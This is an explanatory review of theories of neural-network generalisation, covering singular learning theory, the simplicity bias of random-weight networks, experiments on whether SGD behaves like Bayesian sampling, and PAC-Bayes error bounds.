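The learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of weights shrinks close to the solution, while the prior probability P(*f*) is the total volume of weights that compute a function. Murfet stresses that the total size of a region affects only the constant term in Watanabe's formula. With few examples, this term can outweigh the difference in λ.

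### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can calculate V(*t*) directly for a network with millions of weights, but researchers can estimate λ by sampling. They start from the trained weights and draw nearby settings at random, with probability proportional to exp(−*s* × excess loss). The excess loss is how much a setting's loss exceeds the loss at the trained weights, and the researchers choose the number *s*. A large *s* keeps the samples close to the best fit.

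If V(*t*) is proportional to *t* to the power λ, the average excess loss of these samples is λ/*s*. Rearranging gives the estimate

λ ≈ *s* × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)

A common choice for *s* is *n*/log *n*, which is about 1,086 for 10,000 examples. If the sampled networks have an average loss 0.01 higher than the trained network, λ is about 10.9. Directions in weight space that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ, and each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2.

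The sampler takes repeated gradient steps with added random noise, and a penalty pulls it back towards the trained weights. The estimate depends on the step size, the penalty strength and how thoroughly the sampler explores the region, so comparisons between networks measured with the same settings are more reliable than individual values. Experiments on networks that predict their own activations use such comparisons to test whether the networks have become simpler.

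### Skalse's objection

A low λ also helps a Bayesian learner predict. Its expected error on new data is approximately *L*₀ + (λ + ν)/*n*. Here *L*₀ is roughly the loss at the solution, and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much predictions vary across the weights that remain plausible. Several introductions to the theory therefore presented it as an explanation of why neural networks generalise.

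Joar Skalse, who co-authored the 2019 proofs about threshold units, argues that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Any sufficiently smooth model satisfies the theory's assumptions, including models that generalise badly from small samples. The functions a Bayesian learner favours depend on its prior and its parameter-function map, and the theory specifies neither, so it gives no reason to expect functions with low λ to be simple. Classical theory had already established that any reasonable learner generalises with unlimited data, so Skalse considers singular learning theory's results for very large *n* less useful than they look.

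To illustrate the point, Skalse describes a model with fifteen weights that computes polynomials:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁*x*⁴ + θ₂θ₃*x*³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x* + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the training data consist of the single point *f*(1) = 1. The functions 1, *x*, *x*², *x*³ and *x*⁴ all fit it. The constant function 1 is the most natural guess, but it requires the product of five weights to equal 1. The function *x*⁴ requires only θ₁ = 1 and constrains the other weights less. Skalse concludes that *x*⁴ has the lowest λ, so the model is biased towards the least plausible of the five functions.

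That conclusion is not quite right for this polynomial, because λ is 5/2 whichever of the five functions generates the data. Each of the five coefficients adds 1/2. The extra freedom around *x*⁴ affects only a much smaller log log *n* term, which the short formula omits.

The general objection still holds, because a model with a single weight *w* can have the property that Skalse describes. One example is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *w*⁴)*x*², which is *x*² at *w* = 0 and zero everywhere at *w* = 1. Moving *w* from 0 to 0.1 only changes the coefficient of *x*² from 1 to 0.9999, while moving it from 1 to 0.9 changes the coefficient from 0 to 0.34. As a result, λ is 1/8 for *x*² and 1/2 for the zero function, although the zero function is simpler.

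Murfet agreed in the discussion that such models exist. He explained that λ measures how complex a function is to represent in one particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity does not refer to any such model. In his view, singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. In 2023 its exact results about neural networks covered only a few cases, such as tanh networks and deep linear ones. Murfet also accepted that some introductory posts had led readers to expect more.

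Skalse and Murfet still disagree about which approach is more promising. Skalse thinks low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an extra assumption about the parameter-function map. He argues that once researchers know the map favours simple functions, they no longer need the theory to explain generalisation. Murfet thinks the theory has made progress by reducing the question of generalisation to the question of why *L*₀, λ and ν are low. Both expect the theory to help explain sudden changes during learning, like the switch from A to B above.

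### The description-length reply

Another participant in the discussion tried to connect volume with simplicity by counting bits. The argument applies a version of Dingle and colleagues' upper bound directly to regions of weight space. Instead of using a codeword, the participant describes a function by repeatedly halving the weight space, with one bit each time to record which half to keep, until only weights that compute the function remain. A function that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes about ten bits, so if the map from weights to functions is simple, a function with a large volume must have a short description. The participant suggests that λ roughly measures the number of bits needed to locate the region, which would link λ to Kolmogorov complexity.

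This partly answers Skalse. It rules out a large volume for a very complex function, but like the original bound it holds only up to a constant, so it cannot compare functions whose descriptions differ by only a few bits, such as zero and *x*². The participant also acknowledged that the step from λ to a number of bits is uncertain. For example, one large square and a hundred small ones can cover the same area, but it is unclear whether both take the same number of bits to locate.

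More seriously, the participant also pointed out that the argument applies equally to polynomial models, which can generalise poorly. Because the argument gives only an upper limit, it also allows blind spots, which are simple functions that fill very little of a model's weight space. Ordinary feed-forward networks, for instance, have difficulty expressing short programs that contain loops. The reply does not explain why neural networks would have fewer harmful blind spots than other models.

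Bushnaq's later *From SLT to AIT* (2025) also connects the two theories. It derives an upper bound on the prediction error of a Bayesian neural network, and the bound holds even when the test data differ in kind from the training data. The derivation starts from Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal in which a Bayesian learner considers all possible programs. *From SLT to AIT* notes that this ideal needs neither unlimited data nor independent samples from one fixed source.

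Watanabe's formula becomes exact only as *n* goes to infinity, so its accuracy for real networks is also uncertain. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the formula's errors at realistic amounts of data could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. Murfet reports that the formula worked surprisingly well in small experiments, but considers its accuracy for language models an open question.

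### How depth affects sensitivity

An explanation specific to neural networks must start with what their layers do to inputs. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied very wide networks with random weights that classify strings of *d* bits into two classes. Louis cites their proof about sensitivity to input changes.

"Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions" proves that when a ReLU network with random weights classifies strings of *d* bits, for large *d*, the nearest string with a different classification is on average at least √(*d*/(2π ln *d*)) bits away. That is about 5 bits for strings of 1,000 bits and 13 for strings of 10,000, compared with one bit for a function chosen uniformly at random. If bits are flipped in random order until the classification changes, the average number of flips grows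 in proportion to *d* for the network, but is only two for the random function.

Each input bit has only a small influence on the output. In a wide random ReLU network, flipping one bit shifts the raw output by at most about 2/√*d* of its typical size, where *d* is the number of input bits. For 1,000 bits, that is 6 per cent. The shifts go in both directions and partly cancel, so after *h* flips their combined size is about 2√(*h*/*d*) of the typical output. It takes about *d*/4 flips for the combined shift to be as large as the typical output and change its sign.

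Adding ReLU layers does not make the network more sensitive, because in the wide limit this ceiling on the effect of a bit flip is the same at any depth. With tanh units, some weight settings make the sensitivity grow exponentially with the number of layers. The smallest number of bit flips that changes the class still grows with *d* in the same way, but the constant factor can be tiny.

De Palma and colleagues proved the two growth rates for infinitely wide networks, but the figure of *d*/4 comes from an informal argument. They also measured both quantities in finite ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The distance to the nearest change of class matched the predicted constant to within 1.5 per cent, and the number of random flips was about *d*/3. For deeper networks, the paper offers only the theory.

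All insensitive functions are simple, but some simple functions are so sensitive to their input that a random network is very unlikely to compute them. Parity, which is 1 when the input contains an odd number of ones, has a very short program, but flipping any single bit changes its value. The result therefore implies that a random ReLU network computes parity with a probability exponentially small in *d*.

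### Layered logical machines

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, solves a related system exactly. The machine passes *k* input bits through layers of *k* nodes each to a final node, which outputs one bit. Each node computes a Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below, chosen uniformly at random from all such functions. With no layers beneath the final node, the machine is equally likely to compute any Boolean function of its input.

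Adding a random layer can change how many inputs produce a 1, because the layer can send different inputs to the same pattern. There are 2ᵏ input patterns, and the layer sends each to a random pattern in the layer above. Suppose the rest of the network, above this layer, outputs 1 for a quarter of its patterns. Each input then has a one-in-four chance of producing a 1, so the new number of ones is a quarter of 2ᵏ on average but varies by chance. The number drifts further with each added layer. If it reaches zero or 2ᵏ, the output no longer depends on the input, and adding more layers cannot change that.

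For two inputs, Fink's theory gives these probabilities for each individual function:

| Layers beneath the final node | Always 0 (same for always 1) | AND, OR and others with one or three ones | Copy, exclusive OR and others with two ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

In larger machines, the probabilities of the non-constant functions settle so that every number of ones is about equally likely, as it is for the threshold unit without a bias term. A function with few ones or few zeros is therefore exponentially more likely than a balanced one. The two constant functions become dominant more slowly, and at great depth each has a probability close to 1/2. The depth at which they begin to dominate grows in proportion to 2ᵏ, so it is more than a hundred layers for seven inputs.

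The probabilities at each depth are exact, but the near-equality of the counts and the location of the turning point depend on approximations. Fink checked the probabilities by enumerating every possible machine for the smallest cases and sampling two million machines for each larger one. A second paper, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026), derives a formula for any finite depth and also finds that the bias peaks at a depth proportional to 2ᵏ before the collapse.

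However, the theory covers only one kind of simplicity. A function's probability depends only on how many ones it outputs, so at every depth, copying the last input is as likely as an irregular function with the same number of ones. This corresponds to entropy, which Valle Pérez and colleagues considered the weakest of their measures. The machine also differs from a neural network in that its nodes can compute functions, such as exclusive OR, that no single threshold unit can. Fink conjectures that any repeated application of irreversible rules produces a bias towards simplicity, but the proof covers only this machine.

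### Width against depth

Berchenko (2024) argues in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* that width and depth can both produce simple functions, but by different mechanisms. He starts from the difference between building an object from random parts and picking a finished object at random. For instance, a random logical formula made of ANDs and ORs is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one.

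Berchenko proves that this bias can be enough for good predictions, even when the learner just builds random formulas until one fits the training data. If a small formula can compute the correct function, the learner will find a formula for it after a limited number of attempts. A function that is often wrong is exponentially unlikely to fit a large sample. The search therefore probably ends on a function that predicts well. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million examples, the theorem covers target functions that need on the order of 100,000 logical operations.

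In a wide network, simplicity comes from averaging. Each output is the sum of many small random contributions, so the network behaves like a Gaussian process and its output varies smoothly with the input. Berchenko takes this from earlier theory on infinitely wide networks. Under that theory's assumptions, drawing random weights until the network fits the data gives the same distribution of functions as gradient descent.

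A deep, narrow network is likely to compute a simple function because each added layer is another chance for the output to become constant. Suppose a ReLU network has *w* units per layer and no bias terms. If all the weights into one layer are negative, every unit in that layer outputs zero, and so does every later layer. The probability of this is 2^(−*w*²) per layer, or 1 in 512 for three units. With enough layers, it is almost certain to happen in at least one of them, and the network then gives the same output for every input.

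Berchenko proves a similar result for other activation functions that output zero when their input is zero, provided the standard deviation of the weights is less than 1/√*w* divided by the function's slope at zero. Each layer then tends to shrink small signals, and inputs near zero converge to zero.

A network that outputs a constant cannot fit useful data, so Berchenko also considers deep networks that fit their training data. With high probability, such a network gives a new input one of the outputs from the training set, and it is more likely to give the output of a more similar training example. Among other restrictions, this theorem assumes that there are fewer examples than input dimensions and that the training inputs are at right angles to one another. Berchenko concludes from his results, which are all proofs or proof sketches, that simplicity bias is nearly unavoidable.

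### Activation functions and the size of the weights

Measurements on standard architectures do not support such a general conclusion. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a two-dimensional grid of points, so that its outputs form a greyscale image. The image is smooth if the network computes a simple function and closer to static if the function is complex.

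Three measures of complexity agreed closely: the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce the image, the average order of the polynomials needed, and how well a Lempel-Ziv method compressed the outputs. The table lists how each part of the architecture affected them.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low complexity at every depth and weight size tested |
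| GELU, Swish and SELU units (smooth relatives of ReLU) | Low complexity, with a slight rise for deeper networks or larger weights |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Complexity rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Width | No effect |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's signals to a standard size) | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Very low complexity for all activation functions |
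| Multiplying internal signals together | Higher complexity, even with ReLU units |

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. With ReLU units the level is low, and almost every random ReLU network they sampled computed a simple function. These networks can still express complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is unlikely to find.

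ReLU networks keep their simplicity bias as weights grow because scaling up the weights and bias terms together only stretches the output. A tanh unit is nearly linear over the relevant range when its weights are small, but large weights turn it into an abrupt step, and further layers combine these steps into finer patterns. Residual connections limit this added complexity by letting signals bypass the nonlinear units.

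Depth leads to constant functions in Berchenko's theorem but to complex functions in the measurements. The two results can be reconciled because they involve weights of different sizes. For units such as tanh, the theorem requires a standard deviation below 1/√*w*, so that each layer shrinks small differences between inputs. The smallest standard deviation that Teney and colleagues used is exactly 1/√*w* when neighbouring layers are equally wide, and with the larger ones, layers can magnify differences instead. Mingard and colleagues use this transition from ordered networks, which shrink differences, to chaotic networks, which magnify them, to vary the prior in experiments on training.

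These findings are experimental results rather than proofs, and most come from networks with only two inputs. A single complexity score also doesn't capture the visibly different kinds of pattern that each activation function produces in the images. However, Teney and colleagues found that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also produce low-complexity sequences when their weights are random.

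To check that simplicity is not automatic, they also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. Its weights set the strengths of waves of every frequency, so random weights give all frequencies equal importance and the images look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

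## Whether gradient descent follows the random-weight prior

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing weights at random, so the simplicity bias of random weights can explain generalisation only if it survives training. The usual assumption is that training finds each interpolating function about as often as random sampling would, if someone drew weights at random and discarded every network that made a mistake on the training data. In symbols,

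P_SGD(*f* | *S*) ≈ P(*f* | *S*)

The right-hand side is the posterior from random weights. The left-hand side is the probability that a network with random starting weights computes *f* after stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has trained it to zero error on the training set *S*. In the three-bit example, the rule "copy the last bit" had a posterior probability of 60 per cent. If the assumption holds, about 600 of 1,000 training runs, each with new starting weights, should end with that rule.

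The rival view is that gradient descent itself supplies the inductive bias. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe this, and they have tried to characterise the bias mathematically.

### Two claims about simplicity

Saying that networks are biased towards simple functions can mean that a network with random weights is more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one. It can also mean that when a trained network fits its training data exactly, the function it has learned is usually simple.

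Even if random weights favour simple functions and training works exactly like random sampling, training may not usually find a simple function, because the complex functions that fit the data can be so numerous that they are more likely in total. If one simple function and a million complex ones fit the data, and the simple one is 1,000 times as likely as each complex one, random sampling returns the simple one only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

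If trained networks tend to compute simple interpolating functions, and training finds each function as often as random sampling does, then the preference for simple functions is already present in the random-weight posterior and gradient descent need not add it. Both premises need evidence from trained networks. A match between training and random sampling would establish only the second, so it would not show that trained networks compute simple functions.

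### Why a gradient search might resemble random sampling

Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting weights, so it may not reach functions in proportion to their volume in weight space. How often it reaches a function depends on the size of that function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that basin sizes should roughly follow volumes when the volumes differ enormously. If one function fills 10²⁰ times as much weight space as another, it should still have the larger basin even if the shape of the loss landscape changes the ratio by a factor of a thousand. If the volumes differ only by a factor of ten, the landscape's shape could easily reverse which basin is larger.

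They compare this with the evolution of RNA. Many more sequences fold into some shapes than into others, and an evolutionary search tends to reach the common shapes first, roughly in proportion to how often random sequences produce them. The comparison suits networks whose training stops as soon as they fit the data, because it does not require the search to reach equilibrium.

A second argument does rely on equilibrium. If small random disturbances are added to gradient descent, the weights eventually visit each region of weight space with the probability that a Bayesian posterior assigns to it. SGD is already noisy because it estimates each gradient from a few examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from the posterior if this noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space, and had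 the right overall strength. Real gradient noise, however, is stronger in some directions than in others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the bouncing approximates the posterior near that optimum. The sampling assumption is about how often training reaches one optimum rather than another, which this result doesn't establish.

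Gradient descent can also have a bias unrelated to volume. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof about logistic regression, which uses a flat boundary to classify examples into two classes. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the one farthest from the nearest examples. Random sampling accepts any boundary that separates the classes, however close it is to an example.

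### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption by estimating both probabilities for the same functions. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰, fit the training data.

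They trained the network a million times from different random starting weights, stopped each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each set of predicted test labels appeared. They then drew a million samples from an approximation to the random-weight posterior and counted again.

The two counts agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten, a small gap given that the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Nearly all of the likely functions also made few errors on the test images, although only about one in 10²⁵ of all the functions that fit the training data makes three errors or fewer.

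The table compares this experiment with two others in the same paper. The overlap columns give the share of each sample made up of functions that appeared in both samples. IMDb is a collection of film reviews that the network had to classify as positive or negative.

| Task | Overlap, trained networks | Overlap, posterior samples | Test error, trained | Test error, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
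| MNIST digits | 97.70% | 99.96% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| IMDb reviews | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| MNIST digits, 20% of training labels random | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |

The overlap for film reviews is hard to interpret, because Mingard and colleagues could only do 2,200 training runs and draw 26,000 posterior samples. Two small samples can contain different functions even if they come from the same distribution. In a further test, a convolutional network learned to sort images of clothing into two groups, and both methods returned the same function more than 99 per cent of the time.

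They also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks that learn in infinitely small steps. SGD found every function that this theory produced, but those functions accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the training runs on MNIST. Random sampling therefore predicted the results of SGD better than this idealised version of gradient descent did.

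The choice of optimiser still affected test error. With batches of 128 examples and a different loss function, the average error on MNIST ranged from 1.02 per cent for RMSprop to 2.63 per cent for Adagrad, two common variants of SGD. With a third variant, Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. The random-weight posterior is the same in every case, so it cannot explain these differences. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects because a learner without any inductive bias would have an error of about 50 per cent, although a practitioner would consider halving the error a large effect.

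### How the posterior was estimated

Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior in these experiments with the Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers. They could not sample random networks until some fit the data, because the chance that random weights fit 10,000 labels is too small.

The results in the table use squared-error loss, which allows exact sampling from the Gaussian process. But this sampling requires the network's raw outputs on the training images to be very close to +1 or −1, with a typical deviation of about 0.045. That is stricter than the condition for ending training, which stopped as soon as every output had the correct sign.

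Most of the other experiments used cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, which needs a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. To correct for this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied all the estimates for each task by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for a small set of radar measurements and about 115,000 for the film reviews. A constant factor does not change which functions are more likely than others, so the correlations still count as evidence, but the agreement in absolute size does not. In these experiments, they also calculated posterior probabilities only for functions that trained networks had already found, so the comparison would have missed any probable function that training never reaches.

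Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that an infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. In a 2025 study of seven-bit functions that partly answers this objection, Mingard and colleagues found that the Gaussian-process posterior closely matched the results of training a network with layers only 40 units wide. Width mattered little on that task, but the test does not cover large networks on realistic data.

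### Where the agreement weakens

The agreement on MNIST depends on the labels having a pattern. When Mingard and colleagues randomised a fifth of the training labels, trained networks still found nearly all the functions that were likely under the posterior, but three quarters of the training runs ended with functions that did not appear in the posterior sample. Limited sampling cannot fully explain this, because the trained networks also made more than twice as many test errors as the sampled functions.

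Mingard and colleagues expected something like this from their argument about volumes. With random labels, no small group of functions dominates the posterior, so the details of the search have more influence on the result.

Agreement was also weaker with less data. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, only about 40 per cent of the Adagrad training runs produced functions that appeared in the posterior sample. Some of the gap may come from sampling, because fewer examples rule out fewer functions, which spreads the probability more widely. Even so, the sampling assumption is best supported when data are plentiful and well structured.

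There is also no direct evidence that the claim holds for functions that generalise badly. Their posterior probabilities are so low that no feasible number of training runs would find them, so Mingard and colleagues can only conjecture that the probability of SGD finding these functions falls in the same way.

### Changing the prior

If the random-weight prior determines what training finds, changing the prior should change the result predictably. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues changed the prior of the ten-layer tanh network described earlier by varying the standard deviation of its weights. The network has a strong simplicity bias when the standard deviation is 1, but at 8 it enters the chaotic regime, where the bias is too weak to keep complex functions from dominating.

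They chose target functions of different complexities, trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. For each target, they repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points. The effect on test error depended on the target:

- On simple targets, the network with the strong simplicity bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weak bias.
- As the targets became more complex, the difference shrank.
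- On very complex targets, both networks predicted poorly.

The function the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually learned functions more complex than the target. Training therefore did not correct for a prior that favoured complex functions.

In another test, they set a ceiling on complexity and discarded every solution above it. This time each learner had 100 training inputs. When a learner picked at random among the remaining interpolating functions, its error rose roughly linearly with the ceiling. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the ceiling was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely chose the more complex functions that a higher ceiling allowed. Both networks can express functions with Lempel-Ziv complexities above and below 70, but in 10,000 samples the strongly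 biased network never found a solution above about 70, and the weakly biased one never found a solution below about 70.

### Predicting the result of training

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict the complexity of the learned functions without training a network. Averaged over many training sets, their prediction is

P(*K* | *S*) ∝ P(*K*) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ

P(*K*) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity *K*, *m* is the number of training examples, and ε is the fraction of all inputs on which a function disagrees with the target. The average covers the five functions with the fewest errors at each level of complexity.

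The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is roughly the probability that a function with error rate ε fits all m training examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs fits the training set with a probability of about 61 per cent. The probability falls to about 0.5 per cent for a function that is wrong on ten inputs, and to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for one that is wrong on half of them. As the training set grows, the functions that still fit it are increasingly close to the target in complexity.

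This factor depends on the target and the amount of data. The network affects only P(*K*), which doesn't depend on the data. Neither factor depends on gradient descent, yet their product reproduced the main features of what SGD learned for both networks, three targets and several sizes of training set. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

This prediction is stronger evidence than the change in test error alone. The standard deviation that sets the prior also sets the starting weights for training, so the larger weights could have harmed training's search as well as the prior. The formula includes only the effect on the prior, yet it predicted most of the difference. However, the prediction groups functions by complexity, so this comparison would not show whether training and random sampling favour different functions of the same complexity.

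Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns on images. They trained tanh networks with layers 200 units wide on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with larger starting weights and more layers, both of which move a network further into the chaotic regime. When they made the MNIST target more complex by replacing 25 or 50 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank, as it had in the seven-bit experiments. They could not calculate the data factor for such large systems, so the evidence from images is qualitative.

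### Training without gradients

Another way to test the role of gradient descent is to replace it. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained a convolutional image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two methods that choose their direction in other ways. All thirteen versions generalised far better than a linear model, so generalisation probably does not depend on one particular optimiser. However, every method improved the weights step by step, which could give them all a shared bias.

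In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found networks without using an optimiser. Their procedure, "guess and check", draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it classifies all the training examples correctly. Apart from the choice of range, the only thing that can make one function more likely than another is the volume of weight space that produces it. Unlike the Gaussian process, this method works with networks of finite width.

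Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The networks found by guessing weights nevertheless predicted much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that generalise badly.

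Chiang and colleagues compared SGD-trained networks with guessed networks only when their training losses were similar, measuring the loss after rescaling the weights to a standard size. They acknowledge that SGD would look much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses. Even among networks that made no training errors, those with lower loss tended to predict better. The comparison therefore excludes one way SGD could improve generalisation, which is by finding networks with lower loss.

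Guess and check also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that labels images at random fits 16 binary labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change one weight at a time or try random changes near the best network so far. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the researchers say this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such searches can have their own biases.

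### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison and traced much of the apparent agreement to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used for SGD. The size of the weights has no effect on guess and check, because scaling up the weights of these ReLU networks only scales the output. But it has a large effect on SGD, because large starting weights make the outputs large, and the loss then becomes tiny as soon as every training example is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients almost vanish, and training effectively stops while the boundary is still close to some examples.

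Peleg and Hein used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 to produce 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

After a single pass through the data from the usual starting weights, the trained networks had losses similar to those of the guessed networks. When Peleg and Hein compared networks with similar losses, those trained with SGD were still more accurate.

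They conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the training data. On this task, then, SGD does not sample in proportion to volume. But volume still accounts for a good part of the result. Random weights that fit 16 images score about 33 percentage points above the 50 per cent chance rate, and SGD adds another 13 or 14.

These findings conflict less with the million training runs on MNIST than they seem to. With only sixteen training images, many functions still have appreciable probability, and Mingard and colleagues also found weaker agreement on small training sets. Their posterior samples also had to give outputs close to +1 or −1, while guess and check accepts networks that are only just correct. This stricter condition may exclude many of the poor solutions that guess and check keeps. A direct test would require running guess and check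 on thousands of images, which is not feasible.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also used the two methods to find out why larger networks generalise differently. If changing the architecture affects generalisation in both guessed and trained networks, the effect comes from the architecture itself, whereas an effect seen only in trained networks must come from SGD.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* addresses the same question with proofs for matrix factorisation, a simplified model whose layers are matrices multiplied together, with or without nonlinear functions in between. The table compares the results.

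| Method and task | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| SGD on images (Peleg and Hein) | Better | Worse |
| Guess and check on images (Peleg and Hein) | Little change | Worse |
| Guess and check on matrix factorisation (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*) | Worse | Better |

In both studies, the benefit of width cannot come from volume alone. Peleg and Hein attribute it to SGD, which leaves wider networks with a decision boundary further from the training examples. The matrix factorisation proof establishes a standard case in which guess and check is certain to generalise worse than gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks improve with width, but Peleg and Hein reply that Chiang and colleagues' way of rescaling the loss is unsuitable for comparing networks of different widths, and that another choice can change the conclusion.

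Results on the effect of depth are mixed. Peleg and Hein found that extra layers harmed trained networks and networks found by guess and check in similar ways, so they attribute the harm to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is always harmful. In matrix factorisation, extra layers help guess and check. The extent to which volume explains generalisation therefore depends on the architecture, the task and the amount of data.

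None of the networks in these comparisons is a transformer, and the largest training set had 45,000 examples. Mingard and colleagues use the random-weight prior only to answer Breiman's question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all. They accept that SGD can add useful biases, especially through feature learning, in which hidden units learn to represent properties of the input that help with the task. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of random weights.

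## Whether simple functions are the right functions

A bias towards simple functions improves predictions only if the correct function is itself simple, or close to a simple one. PAC-Bayes theory turns this condition into a number. It starts from a prior over functions, fixed before any data arrive, and limits the error on new examples according to how probable the training labels were under that prior. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

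### From prior probability to error

Let U be the set of functions that fit all *m* training examples, and P(U) their total prior probability, the quantity written earlier as P(*S*). Valle Pérez and colleagues use this bound:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1)

Here ε is the average error that functions sampled from the posterior make on new examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails because the training sample is unrepresentative. The bound assumes that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that some function labels them all correctly.

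A short argument gives almost the same result:

1. A function *f* with error rate ε_*f* gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε_*f*, so it fits *m* independent examples with probability (1 − ε_*f*)ᵐ.
2. Give each function that fits the sample a score of 1/(1 − ε_*f*)ᵐ, and every other function a score of zero. Bad functions rarely fit but score highly when they do, so each function's expected score is at most 1. The same is true of the average score across all functions, weighted by the prior.
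3. A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 can exceed 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted average is therefore no more than 1/δ.
4. Only functions in U contribute to this average. Dividing it by P(U) gives the average score under the posterior, which is therefore at most 1/(δP(U)).
5. The score rises ever more steeply with the error rate, so the score at the average error ε cannot exceed the average score. Hence 1/(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ 1/(δP(U)), and taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ)]/*m*.

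The version above has slightly larger constants because Valle Pérez and colleagues derive it from a theorem that also covers imperfect fits. Neither version depends on the number of weights. The argument doesn't use simplicity either, and it holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the training data.

With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, ln(2*m*/δ) is about 12.9. If ln(1/P(U)) is 1,500, the right-hand side is 1,512.9/9,999, or 0.151, and the average error is at most 14 per cent.

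If ln(1/P(U)) is 1,500, random weights fit all the labels with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵¹. That probability is tiny, but 10,000 binary labels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, whose average probability is far lower, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so the bound can still guarantee better accuracy than guessing. For a combination with the average probability, ln(1/P(U)) is about 6,931 and the bound is 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

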